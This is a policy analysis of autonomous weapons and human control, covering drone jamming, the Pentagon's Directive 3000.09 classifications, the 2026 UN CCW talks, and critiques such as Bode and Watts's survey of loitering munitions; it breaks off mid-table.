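Enemy jamming may put the strongest pressure on the promise. Rogoway expects CCAs to fight at the leading edge of combat, and the Air Force describes them as aircraft for "contested environments", where an opponent will try to jam their communications. A drone that needs an operator's order to shoot cannot do so if the order doesn't arrive. Commanders who lose drones or pilots this way would have good reason to ask for software that can complete an attack without an operator. Ukraine has already partly adopted such software in the terminal guidance on its small drones.

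Officials have answered worries about delegation mainly by restating the rule. According to the July release, the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This is an unsatisfactory reply to the argument about jamming because it assumes that the link the enemy is trying to break still works. It would answer the argument if it meant that a drone without a link never fires.

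The release also calls the drones "semi-autonomous", but it does so in a sentence about the programme's fast pace, so the word is weak evidence that the design must follow such a rule. If the release uses the term as Scharre defines it, a drone that had lost its link could not attack an enemy fighter, because a fighter is not a fixed target.

Officials could have given better replies than the one they gave. A controller in a fighter 20 kilometres away can use a shorter link than one on the other side of the world, and shorter links are generally harder to jam. Reusable drones, unlike most munitions, can also fly home with the weapon still on board. When a drone holds fire, the Air Force loses a shot but keeps a $28 million aircraft that can try again the next day.

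That argument works for a planned attack on a distant target, but it is much weaker when an enemy fighter is about to shoot at the F-22 whose pilot controls the drones. If jamming starts at that moment, the pilot may die because a drone held its fire, and few air forces would easily accept that risk to follow a rule stated in a press release.

A pilot could prevent this by giving a broad order before entering the jammed area, such as permission to attack any aircraft that fires on the formation. The Air Force could then say that a human had decided on the release. But the software would choose the targets for the next ten minutes, and the pilot could not stop it until the link came back.

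## How governments classify and approve these systems

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not forbid a pilot from giving a drone such a broad order before flying into jamming. But because software would then choose the targets, the drone would count as an autonomous weapon, and senior officials would probably have to approve it first. Some other governments have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that even the Harpy does not qualify. In September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a description that covers the Harpy, but two months later governments failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

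### How the Pentagon sorts weapons

The directive's current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced a version from 2012. It sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- **Autonomous:** once someone has activated it, the weapon "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- **Operator-supervised autonomous:** an autonomous weapon that also lets operators step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.
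- **Semi-autonomous:** the Pentagon intends the weapon to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous because it selects its own targets, even though an operator can stop it.

The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, decide when to fire and steer the weapon to impact. The class also includes fire-and-forget missiles, provided their crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended target will be in view when the seeker switches on. The classification does not require that anyone be able to stop such a missile after launch, so little can be inferred from it about how late a person can intervene.

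An operator may select a group of targets, but it has to be a particular group, such as a certain formation of tanks, and not a general class, such as a model of tank. An officer who orders an attack on the six tanks at a crossroads has selected the targets, while one who orders an attack on any T-72 within 20 kilometres has left the selection to the weapon.

The definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on what people intend it to do. Suppose the US Army buys a munition whose software can pick out missile launchers unaided, then orders its crews always to mark the launcher themselves. The munition is autonomous because it can select targets, but it is also semi-autonomous because the Army intends it to attack only targets a person has selected. Approval depends more on intention than on capability. A weapon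 needs no senior review if the Pentagon does not intend it to act autonomously in any of its modes, though officials must document that finding and commanders may not use the weapon in other ways without approval. Even so, the instruction to crews may be the only difference between this munition and one that needs approval from the Pentagon's top officials.

### The four systems under the directive

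The table shows how the directive's definitions would apply if the Pentagon owned all of these systems. The directive names none of them, and it does not bind Israel, which makes the Harpy and the Harop.

| System | Class | Reason | Official or interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Autonomous | The crew chooses a class of radar, and software picks the individual radar | Interpretation, though the text expressly excludes a general class from "specific target group" |
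| Harop | Semi-autonomous | An operator picks the target on video | Interpretation, which assumes that IAI's account is right and the Harop has no autonomous mode |
| Camera-guided munition that follows a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | A person selects the target, and software only homes in on it | The text officially puts this function in the class; applying it to a particular munition is interpretation |
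| X-47B | Outside the directive | It never carried weapons | The exclusion of unarmed platforms is official; applying it to the X-47B is interpretation |

How a crew uses the Harpy could affect its classification. A crew that sends one after a single known radar, in a search area so small that it should contain no other radar, is using it much like a fire-and-forget missile and could call this use semi-autonomous. But the Harpy would still have a search mode, and the directive requires senior review for weapons with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes. The same rule would apply to a Harop that could also home in on radars by itself, as SIPRI believed it could.

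The X-47B's classification depends on its lack of weapons, not on how well it could land. If the Navy had armed it and someone had entered the coordinates of a building to bomb, it would have been classified as semi-autonomous, even with a computer flying the whole mission.

A munition that follows a chosen lorry would change class if its software could lose the lorry and pick another. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous drones from selecting new targets after losing contact with their operators. The 2023 text no longer gives engineers an explicit instruction about what a weapon must not do when its link fails, though the result is similar on paper. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers must guard against, and a weapon built to choose a new target after losing its link would count as autonomous.

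### No rule that a human must be in the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". Contrary to a common belief, it does not require a human in the loop. It does not mention approval of each target, so a commander who set a Harpy's area, hours and class of radar could claim to have exercised this judgment even though nobody chose the radar that the munition hit.

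Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the revision for not clearing up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also notes that the new text doesn't explain the phrase. The Pentagon has some reason to want flexibility. A gun that intercepts mortar rounds over a desert base may have only seconds to fire and endangers few bystanders, while a munition circling over a town can usually wait for an operator. But the directive could have set different minimum levels of human judgment for different situations. Without any minimums, outsiders have little basis for saying that a weapon breaks the rule.

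Officials have encouraged the belief that a human must be in the loop. In a 2021 press release on small drones, quoted by DiNapoli, the Pentagon said the rules of engagement "still require a human in the loop". An officer who worked on defences against such drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". Both were describing rules of engagement, which commanders can change from one operation to the next. The White House also adopted a rule in 2024 against using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions, but that rule does not cover a munition searching for tanks.

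Other officials have contradicted the belief outright. Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it was possible to have a human in the loop "for every autonomous decision".

The directive is more specific about time and place. A weapon must complete its attacks within the period and area its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or request further operator input before continuing. This would rule out a munition that drifted outside its loitering area and kept searching for targets. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a nine-hour search over a whole province could comply if the commander intended it.

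Screens and controls must also show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. For example, an operator should be able to tell whether marking a truck also authorises an attack on it.

### Getting an autonomous weapon approved

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that finds missile launchers by camera and attacks them without an operator approving each attack, using software like that in the Swedish trial. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that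 are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

The Army must then get a second approval before it puts the munition into service. The under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research among the approving officials, who now look for results instead of plans. Tests must have covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures. The Army also needs trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to detect changes in field conditions. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

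Reprogramming the munition requires a new review if the algorithms, targets, missions, surroundings or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved. If the Army retrained it to attack fuel lorries, the officials would probably have to approve it twice more because the targets would be different. If engineers only added pictures of launchers under snow, the original approval might still cover it. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", and software that learns from each week's fighting could change a great deal through updates that each look minor.

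Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect a staffed base, or a ship, vehicle or aircraft with people aboard, from sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels deployed on operations, whatever the kind of attack;
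- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming.

The last three exemptions apply only to weapons aimed at equipment and other objects, so an autonomous weapon meant to attack people always needs the review. The Army's munition would need it too, because it searches for launchers and does not defend anything nearby. An escort drone with standing permission to protect a crewed fighter might qualify for the second exemption, but only while an operator could still stop it, which jamming could prevent.

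The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases. The rule on appropriate human judgement would still apply, as it does to all the exempt weapons, but the waiver would remove the stage at which officials from outside the service check whether the weapon meets that rule.

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive makes it easier to develop autonomous weapons as long as officials follow existing law, procedures and ethical principles. That description is fair, since the directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and contains no general ban on them.

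### Changes in Washington in 2026

The 2023 text of the Department of Defense directive was probably still in force in December 2026, but the evidence is indirect and none of it is later than July. The department's announcement of the directive was still online that month, though an announcement can stay online after a policy has changed. Also in July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the definitions needed an update, which suggests that they still applied.

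Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that a June order from President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. That instruction alone does not change the rule on human judgement, nor does it show whether the order addresses human judgement at all. It could still affect supervision even if the directive stays the same, because officials under pressure to field a weapon quickly have more reason to ask for a waiver.

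Tan writes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed this disagreement. The Pentagon's rule on human judgement covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it would still apply if the boundary between them moved. But moving the boundary would change which weapons need senior approval. For example, if officials narrowed "autonomous" to mean software that learns, a Harpy could skip the senior review.

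DiNapoli would make "meaningful human control" the standard for the Pentagon's use of AI in developing, selecting and engaging targets. He concedes that the United States has not expressly adopted a universal standard for this, but argues that it already applies a similar one through scattered rules.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would bring the military's drone efforts together. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also form its own component. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November sets the deadlines. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the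 command should begin operating by 1 October.

The mission set out in the memo is building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheaper ones. The mission statement that Vincent quotes does not mention human judgement, but this is weak evidence of any plan to loosen supervision, because a one-page memo about deadlines is an unlikely place to discuss it.

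The new command may receive some of the services' powers, including powers to buy equipment. Directive 3000.09 covers all combatant commands, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for arranging legal reviews of new weapons. If the new command starts buying its own munitions, the Pentagon will need to make clear who there is responsible for arranging these reviews.

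### Definitions that leave out the Harpy

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a proposal (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). From 2024 to 2026, their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had a mandate to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). This let the experts discuss what rules should contain without settling whether they would be binding.

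Governments first had to describe the weapons. The *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), covered a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A government might argue that a seeker which only compares radio pulses with a list does not "identify" anything, and so keep a Harpy outside the rules.

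Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, closed most of that gap before the experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he explained that the description depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or main function. He added that a weapon fits the description if people give it a class of targets and it determines which ones to attack. He distinguished this from a group of targets that people have determined themselves, such as a particular formation.

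That explanation clearly covers the Harpy. The distinction between a class and a particular group is almost the same as the Pentagon's, but intention doesn't matter under the UN description. The Army's hypothetical munition would fall within the UN description because its software can choose targets on its own, even though its crews must always mark the launcher themselves.

Earlier national definitions were much narrower. British military doctrine of 2011 reserved "autonomous" for systems that could understand higher-level intent and direction. In 2018 China told the expert group that the weapons it had in mind had five characteristics: they are lethal, act without human control for the entire task, cannot be stopped, attack regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

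| Definition | Does it cover the Harpy? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| US directive, 2023 | Yes | A class of radar is not a specific target group |
| UN expert group, 2026 | Yes, on the chair's explanation | The Harpy can choose a radar within a class |
| British doctrine, 2011 | No | It cannot understand a commander's intent |
| Chinese paper, 2018 | No, if a weapon needs all five characteristics | It cannot learn, and it attacks only signals that match its list |

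A government using either of the last two definitions could sincerely promise never to build an autonomous weapon and still buy Harpies, because neither definition covers them. Such a promise would not affect any weapon now in service. A munition that picked out tanks by camera would also fall outside both definitions, unless it could understand intent or teach itself new tasks. China told the group in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its own description of them covered hardly any existing weapon.

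### What Israel, Britain, China and Austria want

Israel has the most direct interest in these definitions, because its industry sells the Harpy. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, lists Israel with Russia and the United States as opponents of a binding treaty. This article is weak evidence of Israel's conduct at the November conference, and more detailed reporting on the final night mentions only Russia and the United States. Opposition would be consistent with Israel's 2020 statement to the expert group that people apply judgement over a weapon's whole life cycle. On that view, choices made in designing and programming a Harpy count as human judgement, even if nobody is watching when it dives.

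British policy is less clear. The government has said that it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but in 2024 it declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, despite a parliamentary committee's urging. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that, at a preparatory meeting a week after the experts finished, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the subject. Britain asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but neither called for nor rejected a binding treaty.

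China said at the same meeting that it supported "continuous development of rules for emerging technologies" and hoped for a mandate that everyone could accept. That position leaves it free to support either a treaty or a weaker outcome.

Austria favours a treaty and wanted the November conference to open negotiations on a protocol. It argued that another mandate only for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Its delegate said that "humans must always remain in control". Austria accepted the experts' report but called its level of ambition "quite below our expectations", and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

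### The draft wording on human control

The experts changed the central phrase several times. The March 2026 draft proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that a draft report in July required human judgement and control and listed four measures for putting them into practice. By the end of the September session, the phrase was "control and human judgment".

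The order of the words matters because "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". Someone could read the new phrase as allowing software to exercise control as long as a person exercises judgement at some stage. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the group that it preferred the original wording but could accept the change because the text makes clear that people exercise the control.

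Other parts of the July draft could limit a Harpy mission more than this phrase does. One paragraph prohibited using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the laws of war require. A crew could probably meet that standard when sending a Harpy over an empty desert, but it would be much harder during a nine-hour search over a city, where nobody can predict who will be near each radar. The draft also required tests in realistic and varied surroundings. It no longer included a provision that restricted these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The ICRC wanted that provision restored.

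Turkey joined the consensus with reservations that would considerably weaken the wording. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" beyond the existing laws of war, and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also reads the text as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person authorised beforehand. It had good reason to put this on record, because it owns Harpies and its industry makes the Kargu-2.

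At the preparatory meeting, Russia agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form it should take. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. Under that approach, one state could require human approval of each target while another treated the decision to launch a Harpy as sufficient control, and both could claim to comply.

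In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result", and it is an achievement that governments so far apart agreed on any description. But Turkey's statement suggests that they may still disagree despite the consensus. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises the same doubt in its full title, which ends "Consensus Without Agreement?"

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

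The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Its main decision on autonomous weapons was whether to start treaty negotiations based on the experts' work. The most detailed account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* by Løvold (2026), who openly favours a treaty.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", but hardly anyone seemed able to explain what the term meant.

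At around two on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and it no longer specified that the result would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Mills gives the target date as 2028.

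Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text, though in his account of the last hours Russia refuses the decisive wording. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to opposition from both countries, and Ziegler agrees that the conference could not settle on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The sources agree on the result, but a treaty supporter and a Russian diplomat might assign the blame differently.

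The new process could produce a binding protocol, because the word "elaborate" does not rule one out. But any state that opposes binding rules can block them at the end, as Russia did with the word "negotiate". For now, the conference does not require any state to change how it programs, supervises or sells these munitions. States that want binding rules sooner would have to negotiate them elsewhere, probably without the governments that objected.

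### Legal reviews before a weapon enters service

Existing law requires many governments to examine a weapon before they use it. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a member state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, China and Austria have joined the protocol. The United States, Israel and Turkey have not, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews as a matter of policy. Turkey said in September that it would conduct the reviews mentioned in the UN text only according to its own obligations.

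Reviewers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. For the Harpy, they would probably want to know how often the seeker confuses civil and air defence radars, and what the munition does when it finds no target. They might approve it on the condition that crews keep it away from civil airports.

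A camera-guided munition is harder to review because the number of civilian lorries it mistakes for launchers depends on how many are in the area as well as on its error rate. The same munition could be acceptable near a wood and indiscriminate near a motorway, so a sensible review would approve the hardware and also limit where crews may use it. The review still could not establish that a particular attack was lawful, since that depends on what the crew knew and chose at the time.

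Software updates can also make a review out of date, since a munition reviewed in January may recognise different targets by June. The Pentagon requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers can hardly repeat the full review every time someone adds a few hundred training images, so they need engineers to tell them which updates change what the weapon will attack.

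Governments seldom publish the results of these reviews, and Article 36 does not require them to. They probably keep reviews secret partly because a useful one contains details an enemy could exploit, such as which frequencies a seeker does not respond to or what causes a camera system to misclassify a launcher as a lorry. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs, and Turkey insisted in September that nothing in the UN text should require states to share source code or training data. A government may also fear that its lawyers' written doubts will be used as evidence against it after a strike kills civilians.

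These reasons are stronger grounds for withholding test data than for withholding everything. A government could publish the conditions attached to an approval, such as a maximum search time or a ban on use near towns, without revealing how the seeker works. Outsiders could then at least compare a reported strike with those conditions.

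## How independent analysts judge human control

Because governments rarely publish weapon reviews, researchers and campaigners judge human control mainly from brochures, videos, press reports and interviews. This evidence supports their warnings about weapons such as the Harpy, which choose their own targets. It gives much weaker support to the claim that operators of other munitions have already lost some control, because few people outside the armed forces know how crews use them.

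### The warnings of 2012 and 2013

In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch 2012). The report called on governments to pre-emptively ban "fully autonomous weapons", meaning future weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that help to restrain killing. It also expected the difficulty of holding anyone accountable to weaken the law's deterrent effect.

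Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, used a similar definition in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He described "lethal autonomous robotics" as weapons that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention", and called for a worldwide pause in their creation. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that he contrasted these weapons with drones, whose human operators still decided whether to use lethal force.

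Both definitions separate targeting from flight. The X-47B landed well but meets neither, because it never selected or fired at anything. Yet the aircraft became a standard illustration of the danger. A photograph of it accompanied Smith's (2012) news story, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, and another appeared with Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots*. Popular Science warned that "fully autonomous" was hard to define well enough to regulate, and readers who took the X-47B as an example would have had the same difficulty defining it.

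The Harop also falls outside both definitions if, as IAI says, an operator picks each target. The Harpy fits both, although Human Rights Watch described fully autonomous weapons as a future danger and Heyns reported that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy. They may have been thinking mainly of machines that select people. Human Rights Watch warned against letting machines decide who lives, and Heyns against computers that "decide who should be targeted". The Harpy selects radars instead, which is an important difference, but a radar may have a crew, so an army already owned a weapon that could kill people in an attack on a target no person had selected.

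### Bode and Watts's 24 munitions

Ten years later, Bode and Watts investigated whether automation in loitering munitions had changed what states accept as human control. They catalogued 24 munitions from companies in ten states, which at least 16 states had acquired. They drew only on public sources, namely makers' brochures, government releases, defence journalism, earlier catalogues and social media. They also wrote case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

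| Feature that makers advertise or other sources describe | Munitions, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated or autonomous navigation | 24 |
| Use in populated areas | 18 |
| A fragmentation warhead for attacking people | 14 |
| Software that recognises targets or other objects | At least 8 |
| A human in the loop | Most |
| An abort function | More than half |

Bode and Watts conclude that automation may make human control over particular attacks "more nominal than meaningful", so that a person may still approve each strike but have little influence over it. A soldier who carries a munition in a backpack may have to use it under fire, when it is hardest to check the software's suggestions, whereas advertisements show operators in calm, orderly places. Bode and Watts also fear that an army under pressure may eventually use a munition's latent ability to attack by itself.

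The spread of munitions designed to attack people adds to analysts' concern. An armoured vehicle is rarely in civilian use, so its shape is fairly good evidence that it is a military target. A person's shape is much weaker evidence, because the person could be a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

Better recognition software could also push fighting into towns. Bode and Watts cite an argument that an army facing autonomous weapons will look for "clutter", surroundings full of objects that confuse the software. A tank crew that fears a munition's camera might park between houses, where the software would be less reliable and a mistake would be more likely to kill civilians.

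### From an advertised feature to a loss of control

Bode and Watts warn of three problems with their own evidence. Public information is incomplete, and people use "autonomy" to mean different things. Manufacturers may also exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers and play it down at the United Nations. Finally, the rules of engagement are unknown, so Bode and Watts "cannot claim to know whether these capabilities are used in practice". In the catalogue, Watts and Bode add that they have neither used the munitions nor observed their development and testing.

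These warnings weaken the claim that automation already appears to have reduced the quality of human control. Suppose a munition's software draws a box around a lorry. One operator may accept the box and attack at once, while another may use the time saved on searching to look for people nearby. The munition's brochure would be the same in both cases. The experiments on automation bias suggest that training and screen design affect how operators respond, but the catalogue contains little information about either.

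Even the list of features is less certain than it looks. Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, says that the autonomy that companies advertise often consists of flight corrections on the way to a target that a person has identified. Bode and Watts found references to AI in the Lancet-3, but they don't list it among the eight munitions with recognition software. Whether a munition appears in such a list may depend on how its maker described it in public.

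A claim that automation has reduced human control also needs a baseline. A Switchblade gives soldiers a camera and a chance to abort, which a mortar does not, but they may have less time to study the target than a Reaper crew would. IAI's change from the Harpy to the Harop gave the operator more control. Bode and Watts do not measure how much control crews had before and after automation, and they probably couldn't do so from public sources.

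Bode and Watts's argument about area has a similar weakness. The anti-personnel and anti-armour munitions in the catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres, so a munition that can fly in any direction could strike anywhere within an area of about 79 to 7,850 square kilometres, depending on its range. Bode and Watts treat this uncertainty at launch as a problem for human control. It is a serious problem if software will choose the target, but if an operator will choose it on video an hour later, the uncertainty may only mean that the operator has not decided yet.

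Their argument is more convincing as a warning, because formal supervision has failed with other weapons. Scharre describes two incidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot air defence system shot down friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. A major factor was that people did not fully understand how the weapon worked. The Patriot's software was fairly simple, so operators can misunderstand a munition even if it doesn't use advanced AI. But these cases do not show how often munition operators make similar mistakes.

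Bode and Watts also argue that states have set precedents for acceptable control without openly discussing them. This claim needs less evidence about individual attacks, since buying and selling weapons with autonomous modes can make them seem normal. But the catalogue also contains evidence of a better precedent, because most makers advertise that a person approves the target. Bode and Watts treat such approval as an accepted principle that states should now affirm and strengthen.

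### What a count of weapons can measure

SIPRI's 2017 survey covered many kinds of military systems, so it is better for comparing loitering munitions with other weapons. About a third of the systems it found with automated targeting could attack without a person making the decision to do so. Bode and Watts's catalogue covers fewer weapons but gives more detail on each, with separate entries for autonomous flight, autonomous attack and human control. Both surveys describe what weapons can do, but not how often crews use their autonomous modes.

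Bode and Watts chose their 24 munitions to include established makers, newer ones and weapons that armies had used in war, rather than at random. They also included munitions that never entered service, such as Britain's cancelled Fire Shadow, and left out Iran's Shahed-136, partly because they doubted that it was a loitering munition. A third of the entries are Israeli. The 18 munitions advertised for populated areas make up three-quarters of the catalogue, but they may be a very different share of the munitions that armies own, because the catalogue counts each munition once, whether it was cancelled or is made by the thousand.

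Heather Roff coded 18 autonomous capabilities in 284 weapon systems, but Bode and Watts report that her dataset seems to have disappeared from its host website. Daan Kayser examined only ten systems, four of them loitering munitions, and found that they were gaining range, endurance and a wider choice of targets.

These surveys are old for a fast-moving field. SIPRI's data date from April 2017, and Watts and Bode last checked their links in January 2023, long before Ukraine received tens of thousands of guidance computers. Counting models has also become less informative, because a survey that records only models and hardware will miss software updates.

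### If they are so useful, where are they?

In 2014, Scharre asked why there were so few autonomous weapons like the Harpy when engineers had known how to build them for decades. Many countries had built systems that automatically protect vehicles from incoming rockets and missiles. Yet he knew of only one weapon in service that loitered over a wide area and chose its own targets.

In the 1990s the United States developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, a munition designed to loiter and search a wide area, but never deployed it. A later version included a human in the loop, as the Harop did. Scharre thought the main obstacles to such weapons were practical, such as not knowing where to send them and the risk of hitting the wrong target. He saw no clear trend towards removing people from target selection, though he expected enemy jamming to force armies to decide what a weapon should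 do when it loses its communications link.

In a presentation, Scharre (2018) still gave the Harpy as an example of a fully autonomous weapon. He also noted that at least 30 countries had defensive weapons that could select targets under human supervision.

His doubts about a trend have held up fairly well for factory-made munitions. Bode and Watts cite an estimate that the number of countries producing loitering munitions rose from ten in 2017 to almost 24 by mid-2022, and most of the munitions they studied had an operator. If armies had wanted to remove people as soon as the technology allowed, there should have been more weapons like the Harpy.

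But jamming has since had the effect Scharre anticipated. Ukrainian drones can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilot, and Ukraine has tested drones that find targets themselves. Conditions there also remove some of the practical obstacles he described. A long front line gives commanders a good idea of where enemy vehicles will be, and a drone that costs a few thousand dollars is less of a loss if it attacks the wrong thing. If armies held back mainly because these weapons weren't useful enough, their past restraint is a poor safeguard, since they may stop holding back once the weapons become useful.

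### "Meaningful human control" as a standard

Campaigners often propose a rule that every attack must remain under "meaningful human control". The phrase is meant to exclude attacks in which an operator presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit. The requirement is difficult to turn into a test for real weapons.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed a demanding standard for human control, which Scharre quotes. It requires a commander or operator to have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes since the attack was planned. That person must take an active part in the attack and have time to think about the target and the likely harm. There must also be a quick way to suspend or abort the attack.

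A Harpy without a data link clearly fails this test. A Harop operator can watch the target, take time to think and abort, but doesn't have "full" awareness, because a camera cannot show who is inside a building. An artillery crew fails too, since nobody can recall a shell. Scharre objected that a strict reading would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". He wanted to begin with weapons that states already accept, then explain how a machine that selects the target differs.

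This objection works well against the committee's wording but less well against the general idea. Campaigners could replace "full" awareness with enough awareness to judge each attack. They could also let an artillery crew meet the standard by choosing coordinates from recent information, since the shell lands about a minute later. A Harpy crew launching a nine-hour search could not meet the standard this way.

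Two reports from 2020, one by SIPRI and the ICRC and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, describe control as a combination of measures. Designers can restrict the weapon's targets, commanders can limit where and for how long it operates, and operators can supervise it. According to both reports, adequate control requires all three, so giving a Harpy a small search area would not fully make up for having no operator.

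This approach makes the standard more realistic, but it is still vague. Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Bode and Watts quote, argue that a commander is less able to predict what a weapon will do when it is less reliable or searches a more complex place for longer. That helps to rank missions by the amount of control, but it does not show how much is enough. Military lawyers have worked on the problem as well as campaigners. Cook set out to define the phrase in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's law school. A vague standard can still work, because the laws of war already forbid attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm without setting a numerical limit. But a government that wants to keep a weapon can use a vague standard to defend almost any amount of supervision.

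A rule that an operator must find every target unaided could exclude a more accurate weapon. Suppose operators choose the wrong target in 50 of every 1,000 attacks, while software working alone does so in 20. The rule would then cause 30 extra mistakes. Operators could instead exercise control by checking the software's choices. If they caught half its errors, only ten would remain, though they might also reject some correct choices. Control and accuracy conflict most when there is no time to check, when the operator has no link to the weapon, or when operators are so likely to overrule correct choices that checking does more harm than good.

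The figures in this example are invented, and real ones would vary by location. A government that says its autonomous weapon is safer than a human operator should therefore have to show test results from places like those where it will use the weapon.

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the results were excellent. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the idea that these weapons are unacceptable because they are not human. One version of this idea is that whoever decides to kill must be able to suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. Another is that machines can never obey the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion.

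Heller's critics object that a machine cannot understand the human situation in which it kills. They reply that they do not think soldiers are always good, or that killing is legitimate only when the killer takes a physical risk. Bode and Watts make the related point that an operator can always show mercy, though many soldiers may never do so, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks when its sensor data match the profile. Better accuracy would not address this objection, but it would address the narrower claim that machines will inevitably hit more civilians.

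### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's 2021 proposals are easier to apply because they divide control into separate rules. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous attacks on people and autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it wants effective supervision and limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings. The table applies these rules to a Harpy without a data link and to a Harop whose operator chooses the target.

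| Proposal | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
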